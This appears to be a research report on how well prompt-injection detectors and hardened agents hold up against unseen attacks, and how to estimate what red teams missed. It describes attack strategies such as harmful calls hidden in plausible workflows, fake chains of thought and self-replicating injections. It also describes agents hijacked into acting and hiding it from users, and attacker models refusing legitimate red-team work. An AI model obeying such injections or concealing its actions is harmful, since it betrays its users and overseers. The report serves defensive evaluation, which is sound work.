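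A test set also loses its value with use. If a developer looks at the attacks the detector missed, adjusts it and tests again on the same set, those attacks gradually become part of its training. It helps to keep one set unused until the final decision about release.

### Detection rates, false alarms and finished tasks

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, and the false-positive rate has to be low because attacks are rare. Yet *Gate AI* surveyed published results for competing detectors and found that their developers reported this figure least often.

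The threshold should be fixed before the test. Liu chose each detector's 1% threshold on the same harmless inputs used for scoring, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), the Gate AI evaluation instead uses one threshold for all its datasets and checks whether it still works on a dataset left out of training. This is closer to real use, where developers must set the threshold before traffic arrives.

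The false-positive rate needs an upper bound too. In Liu's tests, a detector called Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo. Even if these outputs were independent, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.9%. On a second benchmark, it flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs. To support a limit of 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent harmless inputs with no false alarms.

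Before release, testers should run the agent with the detector on and record how many tasks it finishes with and without an attack, because false alarms add up over a task's many inputs. For attacked tasks, they should also record whether the attacker's goal was achieved, since the agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's.

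## How do detectors fare against attacks the red team did not think of?

Tests before release mostly use attacks like those a developer has already collected. To see how changing the attacks affects results, Yang and colleagues, who developed CoDeL, rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand. They kept the attacker's goal, the location of the injection and the misused tool the same. The original attacks are instructions, unrelated to the user's task, to take the harmful action immediately. In the rewritten attacks, the harmful action is part of a plausible workflow, and the agent makes several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one.

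The table shows the attack success rate, defined here as the share of the 48 attacks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. The number of successful attacks is in brackets.

| Defence | What its developers trained | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A detector that reads incoming content | 0.146 (7) | 0.333 (16) |
| TSGuard | A detector that checks proposed tool calls | 0.083 (4) | 0.542 (26) |
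| Meta-SecAlign | The agent's own model | 0.062 (3) | 0.208 (10) |

TSGuard's increase is far too large to be due to chance. The other two increases are nine and seven extra successes. Two equally hard, independent sets of 48 attacks would still produce gaps of that size about 6% or 7% of the time.

The ranking also changed. The agent was safer with TSGuard than with PIGuard on the original attacks, but much less safe with TSGuard on the rewritten ones. A developer who relied on the original scores would have picked the worse detector for the rewritten attacks.

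This isn't a neutral test, because Yang and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves and offer CoDeL as a better defence. The success rates also depend on both how hard the attacks are to detect and how persuasive they are to the agent, and the rewriting may have increased both. TSGuard did barely better on the rewritten attacks than no defence at all, which means that the undefended agent obeyed more than half of them. Counting how many of the attacks each detector flagged would separate the two effects.

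TSGuard's result also weakens the case for relying on checks of proposed actions. TSGuard checks tool calls step by step, and a harmful call probably stands out less when it follows several sensible ones. Anthropic's action classifier, which doesn't see tool results, might be harder to mislead, but this comparison didn't include it.

### New subjects and formats

PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim's benchmark for detectors, covers milder changes than a new way of manipulating an agent.

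The three detectors that Shire and Kim trained caught 97% to 99% of 405 attacks with character-level disguises. The training data contained the same types of disguise, so the result doesn't show how well the detectors would catch new types. ProtectAI's openly available detector, which Shire and Kim didn't train, caught 91% of the disguised attacks and 86% of the ordinary test attacks, so these disguises may simply be easy to detect.

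Changing the subject matter hurt the detectors' performance more. For each of four subjects, Shire and Kim collected 250 harmless texts from sources they had not used elsewhere and had a language model write 250 attacks in the subject's vocabulary. The table compares a small neural detector, DistilBERT, with their simple word-based detector.

| Subject | Attacks caught, DistilBERT | False positives, DistilBERT | Attacks caught, word-based | False positives, word-based |
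|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT had a higher F1 than the other detector on ordinary test data (0.983 versus 0.966), but it missed more than half of the attacks phrased in programming terms. On legal texts, both detectors caught nearly all of the attacks but also flagged a quarter of the harmless inputs. Neither problem would be visible in an average over the four subjects.

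The DistilBERT figures are averages over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Across those runs, the standard deviation was 0.002 for F1 on ordinary test data, 15 percentage points for the share of code attacks caught, and 20 percentage points for the false-positive rate on legal texts. So two detectors trained the same way could score almost identically on an ordinary test but perform very differently on an unfamiliar subject.

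Changing the format of text mainly produced false alarms. Shire and Kim took 333 harmless texts that resembled attacks and changed only their presentation. Their strongest detector flagged 72% of these texts when they appeared inside JSON, a structured format that tools often use to return results. It flagged 80% when other text surrounded them and 92% when they followed a heading that looked like a system instruction. The 333 texts came from a larger set, 38% of which had triggered false alarms in its original form. Ordinary tool outputs would trigger fewer false alarms than these texts, which Shire and Kim chose for their security vocabulary. But an agent's detector regularly processes formatted tool output, so a developer who trains it on plain sentences should expect more false alarms in use than in testing.

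### Why a search leaves gaps

Some gaps arise because the same author wrote the training and test attacks. Shire and Kim had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase real examples of two kinds of attack that were scarce in public collections. Their strongest detector had an F1 of 0.997 on the paraphrased test examples and 0.983 on examples from real sources. The word-based detector's shortfall from a perfect F1 was fourteen times as large on the real examples as on the paraphrased ones.

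Shire and Kim kept each family of paraphrases on one side of the split, but this doesn't remove the style shared by everything one generator produces. They therefore treat their detection rates for these two kinds of attack as upper limits. Real examples may also be harder for other reasons, such as noisier labels, so the generator's style may not explain the whole difference.

Other gaps come from the threat model, the developer's written assumptions about what an attacker can do. In PIDS-Bench, the attacker uses six types of attack, writes one message in English and learns nothing from the detector's response. CoDeL's attacker writes into a single tool result. A search needs limits like these to be practical, but they are easy to forget when the result is reported as a percentage. If a detector was tested only in English, its detection rate in Spanish is unknown, even if its English score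 was perfect.

#### Shared blind spots

A developer may also build the attacker, the judge and the detector from the same base model, or from closely related ones. If an attack exploits something these models don't recognise, the attacker is less likely to propose it, the judge is less likely to record it as a success, and the detector is less likely to flag it.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 attacks that work, and 100 of them use a subtle strategy. The judge labels 90% of the ordinary attacks as successful but only 10% of the subtle ones, so the collection contains 810 ordinary attacks and 10 subtle ones. If the detector catches every ordinary attack and none of the subtle ones, its measured miss rate is 1.2% (10 of 820), while its miss rate on all 1,000 attacks is 10%. Collecting more attacks with the same judge wouldn't reveal the problem.

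In practice, the same model or model family often fills more than one role. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a study by the security firm Dreadnode, in which an agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. One model, Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5, both wrote the attacks and judged them, so the reported success rate of 85% depends on that model's judgement of its own attacks. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the judges and one of the two trained agents were Qwen models, though the attacker came from a different family.

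It is uncertain how much this overlap distorts results. CoDeL's attack success rate on AgentDojo was 0.042 with the Qwen agent and 0.051 with a Llama agent, so there is little sign that the Qwen judges favoured their own model family. The judge also received a record of the same task without the injection, which should make a subtle attack's success easier to recognise. Code checks like AgentDojo's avoid the problem for goals that code can verify, such as a payment to the wrong account.

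#### Attackers that refuse

A language model trained to be harmless may refuse to write attacks, even for a legitimate test. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the Dreadnode study, told Help Net Security that the model running the tests sometimes refused because it interpreted the operator's objective as harmful. Refusals were a particular problem with sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Dreadnode chose Kimi 2.5 for both roles to avoid these refusals, but that choice may have left a different gap in the tests.

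When an attacker model refuses requests, the test suffers more than it would from randomly losing the same number of attacks, because refusals remove attacks for the most dangerous goals first. Suppose a developer asks for 100 attacks on each of ten goals, and the model refuses 90 of the requests for one goal. The developer still has 910 attacks, but only ten are for the goal that may matter most. If the developer reports the success rate per attack, that goal counts for about 1% of the result. Someone who wants to cause harm can still pursue that goal by using a model without these restrictions or writing the attack by hand.

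The Dreadnode study looked at harmful and biased replies from a chat model, not injections into an agent. An injection that tells an agent to send a resignation letter is less likely to trigger a refusal than a request about weapons, so refusals may be less of a problem for much agent testing. Dheekonda also thinks skilled people still do better than his agent at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new kinds of target with little history of attacks. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, as nobody had formally compared the agent with skilled people.

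### When training carries over

Training on one kind of attack can protect a system against other kinds, an effect researchers studied well before anyone built detectors for agents. *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2023) tested it on text classifiers and on detectors of malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). An unrealistic attack on a malware detector might change the numbers that describe a program without regard for whether such a program could exist, while a realistic attack has to leave a program that still works. Training on unrealistic attacks sometimes protected against realistic ones just as well as training on realistic attacks did, but in other cases it helped only a little.

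The nearest equivalent for agents is a search that queries only the detector, because the texts it finds may have no effect on an agent. Those texts may still be good training data, but results on older detectors were mixed, so a developer has to test whether they help in each new application.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then trained it further on examples it had wrongly allowed. They measured robustness by how long contractors needed to find an example that the classifier wrongly allowed. The further training raised that time from 13 minutes to 26 for contractors with a tool that helped them edit the text, and from 20 minutes to 44 for those without it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary data.

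This is direct evidence that adversarial training can make a separate detector harder for people to beat, although the task was much simpler than protecting an agent. Still, an attacker who finds a gap every 26 minutes on average, at a steady rate, has a 99% chance of finding at least one in two hours. Doubling the time needed to find a gap helps most against attackers who give up early or whom the operator can lock out after a few attempts.

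#### CoDeL on attacks it had not trained on

Without further training, Yang and colleagues' agent was tested on two sets of attacks (AutoDojo and ASPI) that adapt their injections to the defence they face. In the table, a dash marks a rate the paper gives only in a chart.

| Defence | What its developers trained | AutoDojo | ASPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeL | The agent's own model | 0.081 | 0.124 |
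| Meta-SecAlign | The agent's own model | 0.189 | 0.175 |
| TSGuard | A separate detector | – | 0.195 |
| PIGuard | A separate detector | about 0.42 | 0.299 |

CoDeL had the lowest attack success rate on both sets, so its training carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The rates were still two and three times as high as the 0.042 on its own AgentDojo test. Both sets also build on AgentDojo, whose tools and types of task the agent had encountered in training, so they provide evidence about new attacks but very little about new settings.

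In a third test, Yang and colleagues used 132 attack scenarios that CoDeL's search had found against an agent that never learned. They grouped the attacks by how long the agent behaved normally before it deviated. The attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.263 to 0.421 as this delay grew, while the rate against CoDeL was the lowest throughout. CoDeL had an advantage because its training attacks came from the same type of search.

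There is also reason for some caution about the detectors' figures. On the InjecAgent benchmark, Yang and colleagues report that adding PIGuard raised the attack success rate of the Qwen agent from 0.221 to 0.431. It is not obvious how a filter that blocks suspicious content could nearly double that rate. The increase may come from how the experiment handled blocked content, and the same problem could affect PIGuard's other results in the paper.

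#### What GPT-Red discovered

MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red found an attack strategy that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before, which they call a fake chain of thought. It makes a model treat a false conclusion as one it has already worked out and checked. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), the strategy worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

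The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that in OpenAI's comparison, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. But these rates don't measure how varied the attacks were. Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, praised its persistence in "drilling down into an attack that it has discovered", which is a different skill from thinking of many kinds of attack.

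OpenAI's most recent example is an injection that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task and also repeat the injected text in something it sends or saves, such as an email. Another agent that reads the email could then be hijacked too. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June 2026 and OpenAI's announcement to 25 September. In one simulated case, an agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the attack into a file. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls, and its examples show a single agent reproducing an injection but don't show the injection spreading to another agent.

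It's less clear how much of this idea came from the search. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained the attacker with copying as an added objective. In those experiments, people supplied the goal and the search found a way to achieve it. It's unclear whether the first case, in June, appeared before anyone set that goal.

OpenAI described the self-copying prompt as a novel type of attack, but researchers had built one before. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes Morris II, which a team from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit tested on models including ChatGPT and Gemini. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, dates that work to March 2024. The fake chain of thought is therefore better evidence that a search can find attacks its developers didn't know about, although only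 OpenAI's own researchers say it was new to them.

The experiments with self-copying injections also used closely related models for the attacker and the agent. CBINEWS reports that both were based on GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file cases. In a more complicated case involving Slack messages, both were GPT-5.5. An attacker may more easily exploit the weaknesses of a model like itself, so these successes don't show how well the search would work against an unrelated model.

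### What a good score permits one to infer

A successful attack in a test proves that the detector has a weakness, at least in the tested setup and if the judge was right. A failed attack proves much less, because another wording or strategy might have worked. A good score is therefore evidence only that the detector handles attacks from the tested sources and in the tested formats, at the threshold and amount of searching used. Comparing scores on the same attacks can also show whether a new version is better than the old one, which is often what a developer needs to know.

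The results for GPT-5.6 show most clearly how much the choice of attacks matters, because OpenAI tested it in so many ways. The rates below are for the agent without a separate detector. Help Net Security reports the first and third, and the other two come from the tests by Wallace and colleagues described in the previous section.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
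| New indirect injections that GPT-Red fitted to GPT-5.6 | below 4% |
| Fake chain of thought | below 10% |
| Sets held out of training | from 11% to just under 50% |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. All of them are correct, but none is the rate at which the agent would fail against real attackers. A reader who saw only the first row could easily conclude that OpenAI had almost solved the problem. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so an excellent score on one of them is no longer very informative.

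An agent that resists more attacks during training can still be easier to hijack on test tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate during training fell from 0.404 to 0.045 within three rounds and eventually reached zero, but it was 0.097 on test tasks. With CoDeL's changing attacks, the rate during training ended higher, at 0.032 in the last round they show, but the rate on test tasks was lower, at 0.042.

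Attack success rates can also be low because the agent is failing at its tasks. On AgentDojo with the Llama agent, TSGuard kept the rate at 0.034, but the agent completed none of its users' tasks while under attack.

Developers are most at risk of false confidence after they have trained a detector on attacks like those in the test. Suppose that 90% of real attacks are of a tested kind and 10% are not. The old detector misses 20% of the tested kind and 60% of the rest, so it misses 24% overall. Retraining reduces the miss rate on the tested kind to 1% but leaves the rate on the rest at 60%. The measured miss rate has fallen twentyfold, but the real one has fallen less than fourfold, from 24% to 6.9%.

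That is still an improvement, and the developer should release the new detector. But it would be a problem if the developer trusted the twentyfold figure and let the agent send money without asking the user. Once attackers adapt and half of their attacks are of the untested kind, the new detector misses 30.5% of all attacks, which is more than the old one missed before retraining. The new detector still scores 99% on the stored test set.

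## How can a developer find and narrow the gaps the red team left?

The number of attacks a red team found doesn't show how many it missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they use a sample to estimate how many species live in a forest. Software testers have borrowed two of their methods, and a developer could use them to estimate the total number of attack strategies. Neither method was designed for attacks on language models, and red teams often violate the assumptions behind both.

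### Estimating what nobody has found

Capture-recapture compares two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 40 attack strategies, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 40. If it also found half of all the strategies that exist, its 30 are half of 60. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ strategies and share m, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

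Between them, the teams found 50 strategies, which leaves about 10 unseen. The standard error is about 5, so the unseen number could easily be near zero or near 20.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this method in software security, where it is called the Lincoln index. A review team looks for vulnerabilities in code but doesn't fix them, and a quality team then searches the same code. In a related method, the developer plants vulnerabilities and counts how many the testers find. The developer of a detector could similarly leave a known strategy out of training and see whether the red team finds the gap.

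The estimate is too low when both teams find the same strategies easy. Suppose there are 100 strategies, and each team finds 70% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each finds 40, and they share about 25, so the formula gives 64. The teams have found 55 between them and would believe they had missed nine, when they had missed 45. Teams that share methods and base models are more likely to find the same strategies easy. A strategy that neither team can produce doesn't affect n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate stays the same however many such strategies exist.

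The Good-Turing estimate needs only one collection of attacks. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing and traces it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes. If f₁ strategies appear exactly once among n attacks, the chance that the next attack uses a new strategy is about

U = f₁ / n

If 12 of 1,000 successful attacks use a strategy seen only once, U is 1.2%, because that is the chance that an attack picked at random uses a strategy found in none of the other 999. At that rate, the search would need about 83 more successful attacks, on average, to find a new strategy.

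*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states an error bound that McAllester and Ortiz proved for independent samples. At 95% confidence, the estimate is within 1/n + 2.42√(ln 80 / n) of the true value. For 1,000 attacks, that is 16 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that the true chance is at most 17%. The actual error is probably under one point, but the bound is looser because it has to hold for every possible distribution. To guarantee an error of at most one point, a developer would need about 257,000 independent attacks, and attacks from a search that keeps rewriting its own successes aren't independent.

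In the strategy library that Wang and colleagues built with PIMiner, two of the seven strategies supply 79 of roughly 99 examples, and two others have one example each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next example uses a new strategy is therefore about 2%. But PIMiner chose which examples to keep, so they aren't a random sample. It also found several strategies against only one target model, which suggests that the chance could be higher than 2% against a new target.

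#### When the search changes or can't reach

Böhme's method assumes that the chance of producing each strategy stays roughly the same throughout the search, but an attacker in training changes as it learns. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three training runs in which the spread of the attacker's attacks, measured by embeddings within each type of target behaviour, fell by 37% to 39% while its success rate rose above its starting level. The drop was smaller when attacks of similar length were compared. Because the attacker repeats itself in such a run, fewer strategies appear only once, and the Good-Turing estimate falls even if many strategies remain undiscovered.

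*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) addresses a different problem, which is that a guided fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it learns from earlier inputs. The paper proposes estimators that allow for this, but a developer can't assume that they would also correct for an attacker whose range of attacks is narrowing.

Even with a stable search, the estimate covers only what the search can produce. Böhme compares this to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh.

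The result also depends on what counts as one strategy. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of published attacks on language models, counted 2,521 differently named groups of attacks. Its taxonomy has 507 types, 401 of which appear in the papers it covered. The audit describes its main categories as design choices. Labelling errors and splitting one strategy into ten finer ones will both usually create more strategies that appear only once. In the example above, the estimate depends on just 12 attacks, so a few wrong labels would change it considerably.

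*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) forecasts the chance that at least one of N jailbreak attempts will succeed, assuming that success rates vary between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution. This helps predict how likely a known method is to succeed with more tries, but it doesn't estimate how many methods the red team hasn't found.

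Both borrowed estimates are better at showing that a search is incomplete than that it is complete. If two teams' lists barely overlap, or many strategies appear only once, the search is probably far from finished. If the lists overlap heavily, or few strategies appear only once, the search could be nearly complete, or it could keep finding the same strategies and missing others.

### Attacks from other people

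A developer can make the two searches more independent by getting one set of attacks from people and the other from a program. One large collection of human attacks comes from a contest that the company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI developers and government institutes, with prizes totalling $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, whose scenarios OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red.

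The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools such as email, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a screen. In each one, participants could fill a marked space in a single source, such as an email or a code comment. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

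In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Code checked the action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with a pass mark of 7. Gray Swan hid the names of the 13 models so that participants wouldn't favour particular ones.

After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Despite Opus's low rate, participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, compared with all 37 for Gemini.

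These results are for agents without a separate detector, because Gray Swan asked companies to switch off their filters. A developer would have to run the attacks through a detector to learn anything about it. Most developers can't easily do this, because Gray Swan published only 95 of the successful attacks, all against a Qwen model. AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and the British and American government institutes received all the attacks.

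The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none that had worked on the Qwen model succeeded on Opus. Testing a detector only on the public attacks would therefore mean using some of the weaker ones.

#### How independent are 464 people?

About 50 participants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successes grew almost linearly for every model, which could mean that people kept having new ideas or kept reusing a few good ones. A graph of new strategies over time would show which happened.

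Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts by strategy. They used a language model to tag the attempts and a program to group the tags into nearly 1,000 clusters, then reduced the clusters to 27 strategies. Even the rarest strategy appears in more than 1,000 attempts, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of seeing a new one would be zero. Merging the clusters produced this result, because any unusual strategy was either absorbed into a larger group or dropped.

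The most successful of the 27 was a fake chain of thought, which worked in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts. OpenAI's researchers called the same general idea new when GPT-Red found it. GPT-Red's version, which cites an invented policy and reasons about it, may be more elaborate, and GPT-Red may have found it without help. But people were already using the idea in 2025, so GPT-Red's discovery is weaker evidence that automated search finds unknown strategies than OpenAI's account suggests. Capture-recapture counts overlaps like this one.

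Further contests may add less than their size suggests if the same people return. Gray Swan had already run one in March and April 2025, with 22 models and both direct and indirect attacks (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan repeated the indirect-injection contest several times in 2026, then ran a three-week public bug bounty on production agent systems. The bounty should reveal more about complete products if companies leave their detectors on.

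Human red teamers leave gaps too. In a jailbreak challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 51% of the attack conversations used impersonation or fiction, though another family of attacks had the highest success rate. None used attacks that a program optimises over many trials, because the participants had too little time and computing power for them.

Specialists can also question the threat model itself, for example by asking whether an attacker could change two files when the search allows only one. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team reports that fully manual testing became impractical as the number of products grew. Its specialists now use PyRIT, an open-source program, to help them test more. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for involving the public too, but notes that few organisations have tried this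 on a large scale.

A developer who pays for every successful attack will probably get many copies of whatever works. A bounty that pays much more for the first example of a strategy would give people a reason to look for new ones, but someone then has to decide what counts as new.

### Responding to the first sighting

Some attack strategies will appear only after release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a developer can block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples. A language model reads an example, summarises its strategy and writes similar attacks with other harmful goals. The developer then retrains a detector on these variants and on harmless prompts. Unlike attacks from a red-team search, the variants should stay close to the original.

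The researchers tested this on six jailbreak strategies and three chat models, with Llama Guard 2, an openly available detector, checking the inputs. They attempted 1,000 variants per strategy. Starting from one example of each strategy, the retrained detector cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind. On modified versions, such as a request in Morse code when the training attacks used other ciphers, it cut the rate by 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary prompts rose very little, though the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

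Most of the improvement came from the variants. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the researchers retrained the detector on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when they used the full set of variants. They also tested a defence that used text-matching rules written by a language model. It did well on attacks of the same kind, but lost more of its effectiveness on modified attacks than the retrained detector did.

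These are impressive results for a detector, but the jailbreaks were from 2024 and none of the test attacks used an entirely new strategy. OpenAI later used a similar cycle with prompt injections for Atlas, but mainly to retrain the agent.

#### The delay before a fix

Rapid response does not protect the first victims. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards by examining the model's reply. A hijacked agent may be harder to spot, especially if it hides what it did, as the contest required. If people review a random 1% of an agent's runs and recognise every hijacking they see, the first one they catch will, on average, be the hundredth to succeed.

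More attacks then succeed while the developer writes variants, retrains the detector and tests it. At 60 successful attacks a day, a two-day release process allows 120 more. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single failure can do serious harm. Many of an agent's actions carry this risk, because the agent can't recall a leaked file or easily reverse a payment. Peng and colleagues also note that attackers who learn how the response works may design attacks around it.

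Repeatedly updating the detector for new attacks could weaken it against older ones. Peng and colleagues trained on all six strategies together, so their main results don't show the effect of adding new ones over several months. Keeping the old attacks in the training data makes forgetting less likely, but the detector still has to catch each new strategy within the same limit on false alarms. If the developer has to raise the threshold to stay within that limit, older attacks that the detector barely caught will get through. Checking the minimum detection rate for each strategy, described earlier as a condition for release, would reveal this loss.

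### Detecting unusual behaviour

An anomaly detector learns what an agent normally does and flags departures from it, so it needs no attack examples for training. A simple version estimates the probability p of each tool call, given the user's request and the steps so far, and uses −ln p as its score. If an agent writes to the chief executive in one of every 10,000 out-of-office tasks, that call scores 9.2, while a call that occurs in half of them scores 0.7. The resignation letter would therefore get a high score however the attacker had worded the email.

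But unusual actions are often legitimate, and attacks are so rare that most alarms would probably be false. New users and new tools would cause more false alarms until the detector had learned what is normal for them.

Harmful actions can also look normal. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose ones that fit the agent's job. In one scenario, an agent sorting email marks an important message about a contract deadline as read. Email agents routinely mark messages as read, so the call itself is ordinary. Detecting the harm requires recognizing that this message mattered to the user, which is much harder than spotting an unusual call.

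### What a formal guarantee covers

A mathematical proof could in principle cover attacks that nobody has tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues attempted such proofs for three toxic-text detectors they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't study prompt injections or agents.

Each detector turns a text into a list of d numbers, the activations x of its last layer. A final step, the classification head, computes the score σ(w·x + b), where w and b are fixed after training and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Kezins and colleagues collected the activations of 10,000 known toxic texts and drew a box around them, rotated to fit closely. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in each direction i, the lowest value of w·x + b anywhere inside it is

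z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Because σ always rises with its input, a detector that flags this worst point flags every point in the box. For example, suppose there are two directions, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first and from 0 to 1 in the second. The worst point is (1, 1), where the input to σ is 1 and the score is about 0.73. The proof therefore succeeds for a threshold of 0.5 and fails for 0.8.

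Every box failed, for all three detectors and both thresholds tested. Drawing several smaller boxes around clusters of toxic texts didn't help. A failure proves only that some point in the box gets too low a score, and there may be no text that produces that point. But the detectors also had real gaps. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes scored below 0.07, so any box containing one of them was bound to fail.

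The researchers then replaced the boxes with mixtures of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same activations, and calculated how much of each mixture the detector would flag. The table compares this with the share of 100 harmless texts that the detector flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall. The second threshold is the highest at which the detector missed none of 100 toxic test texts.

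| Detector | Mixture flagged, standard threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Mixture flagged, second threshold | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |

BERT's perfect coverage therefore comes from a detector that flags more than half of harmless texts. The Llama detector caught all 100 toxic test texts, yet its coverage for the mixture was 80%. Its fitted distribution may include many points that no real text produces, or the test may have been too small to reveal some failures.

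These guarantees cover a region of the last layer's activations close to those of known toxic texts. The proof checks only the classification head, so it doesn't ensure that a new toxic text will produce activations inside that region. The single box for the Llama detector contained the activations of only 23% of held-out toxic texts, so even a successful proof would have left most of them uncovered. Kinds of harm missing from the original 10,000 texts get no guarantee. The percentages for the mixtures also assume that toxic texts come at random from the fitted distribution, but an attacker would choose texts that the detector misses.

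### Limiting what the agent can do

Permission limits can give a firmer guarantee because they restrict the agent's actions regardless of what the attacker writes. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict an agent's abilities and stop untrusted content from controlling its sequence of actions. If the agent can save a draft reply but has no tool for sending mail, an injection can't make it send a resignation letter, even with a strategy nobody has seen before. This holds only if the software around the agent enforces the limit, because an injection might override an instruction not to send mail.

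A developer can also make the agent choose its tool calls based on the user's request, before it reads any outside content. The content can then supply details, such as the dates of a holiday, but can't add a new call. This doesn't work for some useful tasks where the right calls depend on what the agent reads, such as handling the requests in a colleague's email.

The attacker can still misuse whatever the agent is allowed to do. In one contest scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the injection tries to make the assistant post a one-star review but report that it posted five stars. The attack uses the same tool at the same step of the plan and changes only the contents. Limits on contents can help where a rule is easy to state, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved recipients, but no simple rule can determine which review the user wanted.

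The software can ask the user to confirm actions that are hard to undo. It should show the actual tool call, with its recipient and contents, because a hijacked agent's summary may be false.
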